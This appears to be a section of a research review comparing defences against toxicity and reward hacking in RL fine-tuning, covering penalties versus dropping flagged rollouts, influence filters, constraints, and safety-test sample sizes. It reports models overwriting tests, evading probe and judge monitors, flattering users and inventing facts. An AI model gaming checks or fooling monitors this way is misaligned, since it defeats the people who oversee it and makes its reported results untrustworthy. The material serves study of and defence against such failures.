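The closest evidence comes from work on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. *Steering RL Training* describes GRPO runs in which Qwen3-4B could pass programming problems by overwriting the tests. The experiment compared penalising flagged answers with dropping them from the update. Without either, the trained models cheated in about 79% of test answers. With perfect detection, penalising flagged answers cut this to about 0%, and dropping them cut it to 0.9%. When flagged answers were only dropped, the model kept trying to overwrite the tests even when its solution was correct, because nothing in training discouraged this.

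When the researchers gave the monitor random errors, penalties still prevented more cheating than dropping did, but they reduced programming ability more. Each result comes from three seeds.

The gap could be wider for toxicity. Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat only 0.09% of the time before training, so dropping answers only had to keep cheating from becoming common. A model that already writes abuse needs training that makes abuse less likely, which dropping answers does not do directly.

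*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports ten seeds with more realistic monitors, namely language-model judges and probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Most runs with a simple penalty still ended in cheating, because the policy learned to produce answers that the monitor misjudged. Dropping flagged answers stopped the policy from shifting its activations to get past the probe, but some runs still exploited errors the probe had from the start. Dropping had no advantage with a language-model judge. The strongest penalties sometimes backfired, and in one setting 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

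Wong and colleagues also trained a medical chat model that could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. They flagged more answers, used easier questions, and either switched to a stronger judge or combined a probe with dropping. Both versions cut this behaviour by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task, where the model could earn reward by inventing facts, the judge version cut invention by 86 points and the probe version by 9. The quality of the monitor seems to matter at least as much as the choice between penalising and dropping.

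A third option is to train on flagged answers but confine what the model learns from them to extra parameters, which engineers delete afterwards. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, using a monitor that detected only one of three ways to cheat. A reward penalty eliminated the detected method, but the model then cheated in another way in about 26% of answers, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. With the removable parameters, cheating fell almost to zero. The method has no published test on toxicity.

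### What a fair test would hold constant

Every arm of the test should start from the same chat model, which should still write some toxic answers, and use the same labels and reward model. The prompts have to match too, because in Wong and colleagues' programming experiments, all undefended runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of those on easy problems. Every arm should also give harmful examples the same weight, since *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) warns that a higher weight may make a model safer but less useful.

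The compute counted for each method should include any influence scoring, extra rollouts and additional models it uses, and each method needs the same number of tuning runs. The comparison should use checkpoints at the same KL distance from the reference model.

An independent judge is necessary but may not be enough. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. People should therefore label a sample of answers from every arm.

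Three seeds are too few to catch an occasional bad run. If a method fails in 30% of runs, three seeds have a 34% chance of showing no failure, and ten seeds have a 3% chance.

Switching a toxicity penalty, a rollout filter and a constraint on or off gives eight arms, which cover each defence alone and every combination. With ten seeds per arm, that is 80 runs. Two more controls would help explain the results. One drops the same share of rollouts as the filter drops, but at random, and the other runs ordinary PPO with a higher learning rate.

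### Combining the defences

No published experiment seems to combine rollout selection with a constraint against toxicity, so the predictions here are mostly inferred from how each method works.

The most natural combination uses reward minus weighted cost as the selection target:

$$g_{\text{target}}=\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[C],\qquad s_i=g_i\cdot g_{\text{target}}$$

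Here $\lambda$ is the current Lagrange multiplier, and $g_i$ and $s_i$ are the gradient and influence score of rollout $i$. The framework of Pingbang Hu and colleagues works with any differentiable target, so this needs no new selection method.

Suppose the reward gradient is $(1,0)$ and the cost gradient is $(1,-1)$. A rollout with direction $(1,0)$ raises reward and harm equally. At $\lambda=0.5$, the target is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, so the rollout scores 0.5 and is kept. At $\lambda=2$, the target is $(-1,\,2)$, so it scores −1 and is removed. A rollout with direction $(0.5,\,1)$ raises reward while lowering harm, and it is kept in both cases.

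The update should use the same $\lambda$ in its advantages. If harm counts only in the filter, a helpful but toxic answer keeps its positive advantage, and the filter can only drop it. If harm also counts in the advantage, a large enough $\lambda$ makes it negative, and the filter can keep the answer as an example to avoid.

The multiplier update should use the average cost of the full batch, before any filtering. If eight answers each have a cost of −1 and two toxic ones each have a cost of 4, the average is 0. Dropping the toxic answers first lowers the average to −1, so the multiplier falls even though the policy has not improved.

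*TAP* (2026) proves that a larger penalty cannot enlarge a group's total update in GRPO, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. If one of eight answers is toxic and the rewards are otherwise equal, the toxic answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. But a larger penalty shrinks the differences between the safe answers' advantages. A one-point lead in helpfulness adds about 0.3 to a safe answer's advantage when the penalty is 10, and about 0.03 when it is 100. A rising multiplier could therefore reduce helpfulness without making the model safer. Normalising rewards and costs separately avoids this.

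*Drop the Act* (2026) combines a filter with a reward change to discourage reasoning that is only for show. A flagged rollout counts as zero reward in the group's average, but the policy does not train on it. If one answer in a group of four correct answers is flagged, the other three get an advantage of +0.58 and the flagged one gets 0. A plain penalty that reduced its reward to zero would give it −1.73. Applied to toxicity, this method would reinforce the civil answers without punishing text that the classifier may have flagged by mistake, but it would not directly train the policy against using slurs.

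*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment that combined a filter with a safety reward. Training rewarded both safe answers and harmful content in the model's reasoning. The model learned to answer safely much faster, so the researchers dropped rollouts that already had the highest safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful, even though its reward encouraged the opposite. A filter based on one reward can therefore upset the balance with another. In a detoxification run, dropping every answer that is already civil would also discard most of the training for helpfulness.

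Two defences that *GEOALIGN* (2026) uses as baselines rest on conflicting assumptions. PF-PPO trains on rollouts with very high or very low scores, because middling scores are often the least reliable. PAR compresses extreme scores, because the policy may have earned them by exploiting the reward model. Running both would concentrate training on the scores that are suspect under PAR's assumption.

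Combining defences also helps less when they share a classifier. If 10% of answers are toxic and the classifier misses a fifth of those, 2% of all answers are toxic but undetected, and neither a penalty nor a filter that relies on the classifier directly affects them.

### Checks before accepting a model

Before training, a team should set pass marks for toxicity, helpfulness, over-refusal, fluency and diversity, and a low toxicity score should not make up for failing another check. Helpfulness needs a comparison with the starting model, as in AlpacaEval, and over-refusal needs a test such as XSTest or OR-Bench-Hard. The 250 harmless prompts in XSTest are too few to detect small changes. A rise in refusals from 3% to 5% is five prompts, little more than one standard error of the difference.

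The safety tests should include kinds of harm and attack that training did not cover. Multi-turn conversations need their own test. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found that people attacking defended models over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, compared with less than 10% for automated single-turn attacks. A model that will use tools also needs tests with tools. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that safety training on chat-style prompts led to good behaviour in chat tests, but misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

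Later fine-tuning can undo safety training even when the new data is harmless. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained five models for safety and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The safety reward fell as the models moved away from their starting point, though it fell less in larger models. Most settings stayed within a KL distance of 0.3 per token, and at about that distance helpfulness nearly collapsed too. A team can repeat this test by fine-tuning its candidate on a few ordinary tasks at several learning rates and plotting safety against KL distance.

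Sabbaghi and colleagues also propose a remedy, FRPO, which trains for the lowest reward that any policy within a set KL distance could have. This works out as maximising

$$-T\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/T}\big]$$

where a smaller $T$ gives more weight to low-reward answers. A policy that always earns 0 and one that earns +1 half the time and −1 the other half have the same average reward. At $T=1$, the first scores 0 and the second −0.43, so FRPO favours the consistent one. In their experiments, this substantially reduced the loss of safety without hurting the later task.

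### How many clean answers a safety test needs

If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=1\%$, this chance first drops below 5% at $n=299$. A team that sees no failure in 299 answers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% on prompts drawn the same way as those it tested. If the team decides in advance to allow failures, it needs 473 answers to allow one and 628 to allow two.

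The 299 answers should come from 299 separately drawn prompts, because several answers to one prompt are not independent. The mix of prompts also matters. If a tenth of them are hostile, the test includes about 30 hostile prompts, and 30 clean answers show only that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 9.5%.

The calculation assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches half, a true failure rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the team needs 598 clean answers.

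The zero-failure test also rejects many good models. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts has a 22% chance of passing, so a larger test that allows a few failures is often more practical. Retesting on the same prompts until a model passes would invalidate the result. If ten candidates each fail on 1% of prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming independent results. The final test needs fresh prompts. If the candidate fails, Chittepu and colleagues suggest falling back on an earlier model.

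### What laboratories have disclosed

Laboratories have published more about how they score answers than about which rollouts they drop. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-5 reward, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard experiments and the safety reward in DeepSeek's 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used it to score the model's reasoning as well as the final answer. It applied rewards from preference models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. Before a round of supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek also filtered sampled answers for quality rather than toxicity, keeping correct ones and removing reasoning that mixed languages.

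OpenAI described a failure of combined rewards in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update did well on the standard tests, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

Anthropic's study of reward hacking found that penalising cheating kept it from spreading into wider misbehaviour when detection was perfect. Recent models have still cheated. Wong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the use of test data to cheat on machine-learning tasks.

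### The defences side by side

The results below come from different models, prompts and judges, so they show how well each defence has been tested but not which works best.

| Defence | Inputs | Added cost | Typical failure | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score in the reward | Harm judge and helpfulness model | Judge call for each answer | Refusals; harm the judge misses | Lee and colleagues: HarmBench attack success fell from 28.7% to 1.7% and 3.3% |
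| Written rules in the reward | Guidelines and a capable grader | Several checks per answer | A weak grader teaches refusal | Mu and colleagues: 97.3% of answers had no disallowed content; 3.0% of acceptable requests refused |
| Dropping flagged answers | Toxicity classifier | Very little | No direct push against toxic text | Reward hacking only: *Steering RL Training*, 0.9% cheating against 79% |
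| Influence filter, once per batch | Rewards; sometimes a few target prompts | Scoring, often repaid by shorter updates | Strengthens consistent reward errors | Pingbang Hu and colleagues: 1.7% toxicity against 7.0% for PPO |
| Selection at every step | Rewards and a target gradient | Scoring at each step; sometimes extra rollouts | Possible drift into bland text | Pingbang Hu and colleagues: 0.7–0.8% toxicity against 7.0% for PPO |
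| Limit on average harm | Reward model, cost model and threshold | Extra models; labelling each round | Oscillation; harm hidden by the average | Dai and colleagues: harmful answers fell from 53% to 2% |
| Penalty on each unsafe answer | Reward and cost models | Similar to a limit on average harm | Weight grows too large and cannot fall | Peng and colleagues: 91% safe answers against 77% for Safe RLHF |
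| Confidence test on the finished model | Held-out prompts and a trusted judge | Extra answers and labels | Prompts change after release | Chittepu and colleagues: 30 models accepted, none unsafe |
| Preference pairs with safety labels | Pairs with a safety label for each answer | Labelling; no reinforcement learning | Over-refusal; new kinds of answer go unseen | Kim and colleagues: 94.3% safe answers; 12.4% of harmless prompts refused |
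| Cleaning reward labels | Several judges or a trusted sample | Scoring the dataset | Wrong labels that form a pattern | *CleanRM*: HarmBench safety rose from 0.665 to 0.727 with SelectiveRM |
| Defences in the weights | Prompts for each expected kind of harm | Extra training before release | Unfamiliar kinds of harm | Feng and colleagues: 0.8% harmful answers after hostile training, against 45.0% |
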